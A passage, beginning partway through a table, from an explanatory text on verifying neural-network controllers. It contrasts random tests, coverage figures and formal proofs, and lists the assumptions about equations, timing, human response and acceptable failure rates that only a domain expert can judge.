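| Clean random runs | An upper bound on the failure rate | The above, and whether the sampled conditions match real use |
| Coverage figure | A list of neurons or states that the tests missed | The threshold or the size of the bins |
| Proof | No violations from any allowed starting state | The requirement, starting set, equations, timing and possible inputs |
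| "Unknown" | A place where the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, which a search can target | The same assumptions as a proof, and the precision of the tool |

A program can check the calculations and measure how close generated pictures are to recorded ones. But only someone who knows the system and its surroundings can judge whether:

- the starting set and the sampled conditions include everything that will happen in use;
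- the equations describe the real plant (the pendulum benchmark has no friction and sets gravity to 1, about a tenth of its value on Earth in metres and seconds);
- the real controller acts at the assumed intervals and without extra delays;
- pilots and other people will respond as the model assumes;
- the camera could see something that the generator can't produce, such as snow or fresh skid marks;
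- a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is acceptable, given the consequences.

The expert can use recordings from the real system to check the proof's assumptions. If a real run starts inside the allowed set but leaves the calculated enclosure, at least one assumption is wrong. Runs that stay inside are weaker evidence, because a loose enclosure can contain them even if the equations are inaccurate.
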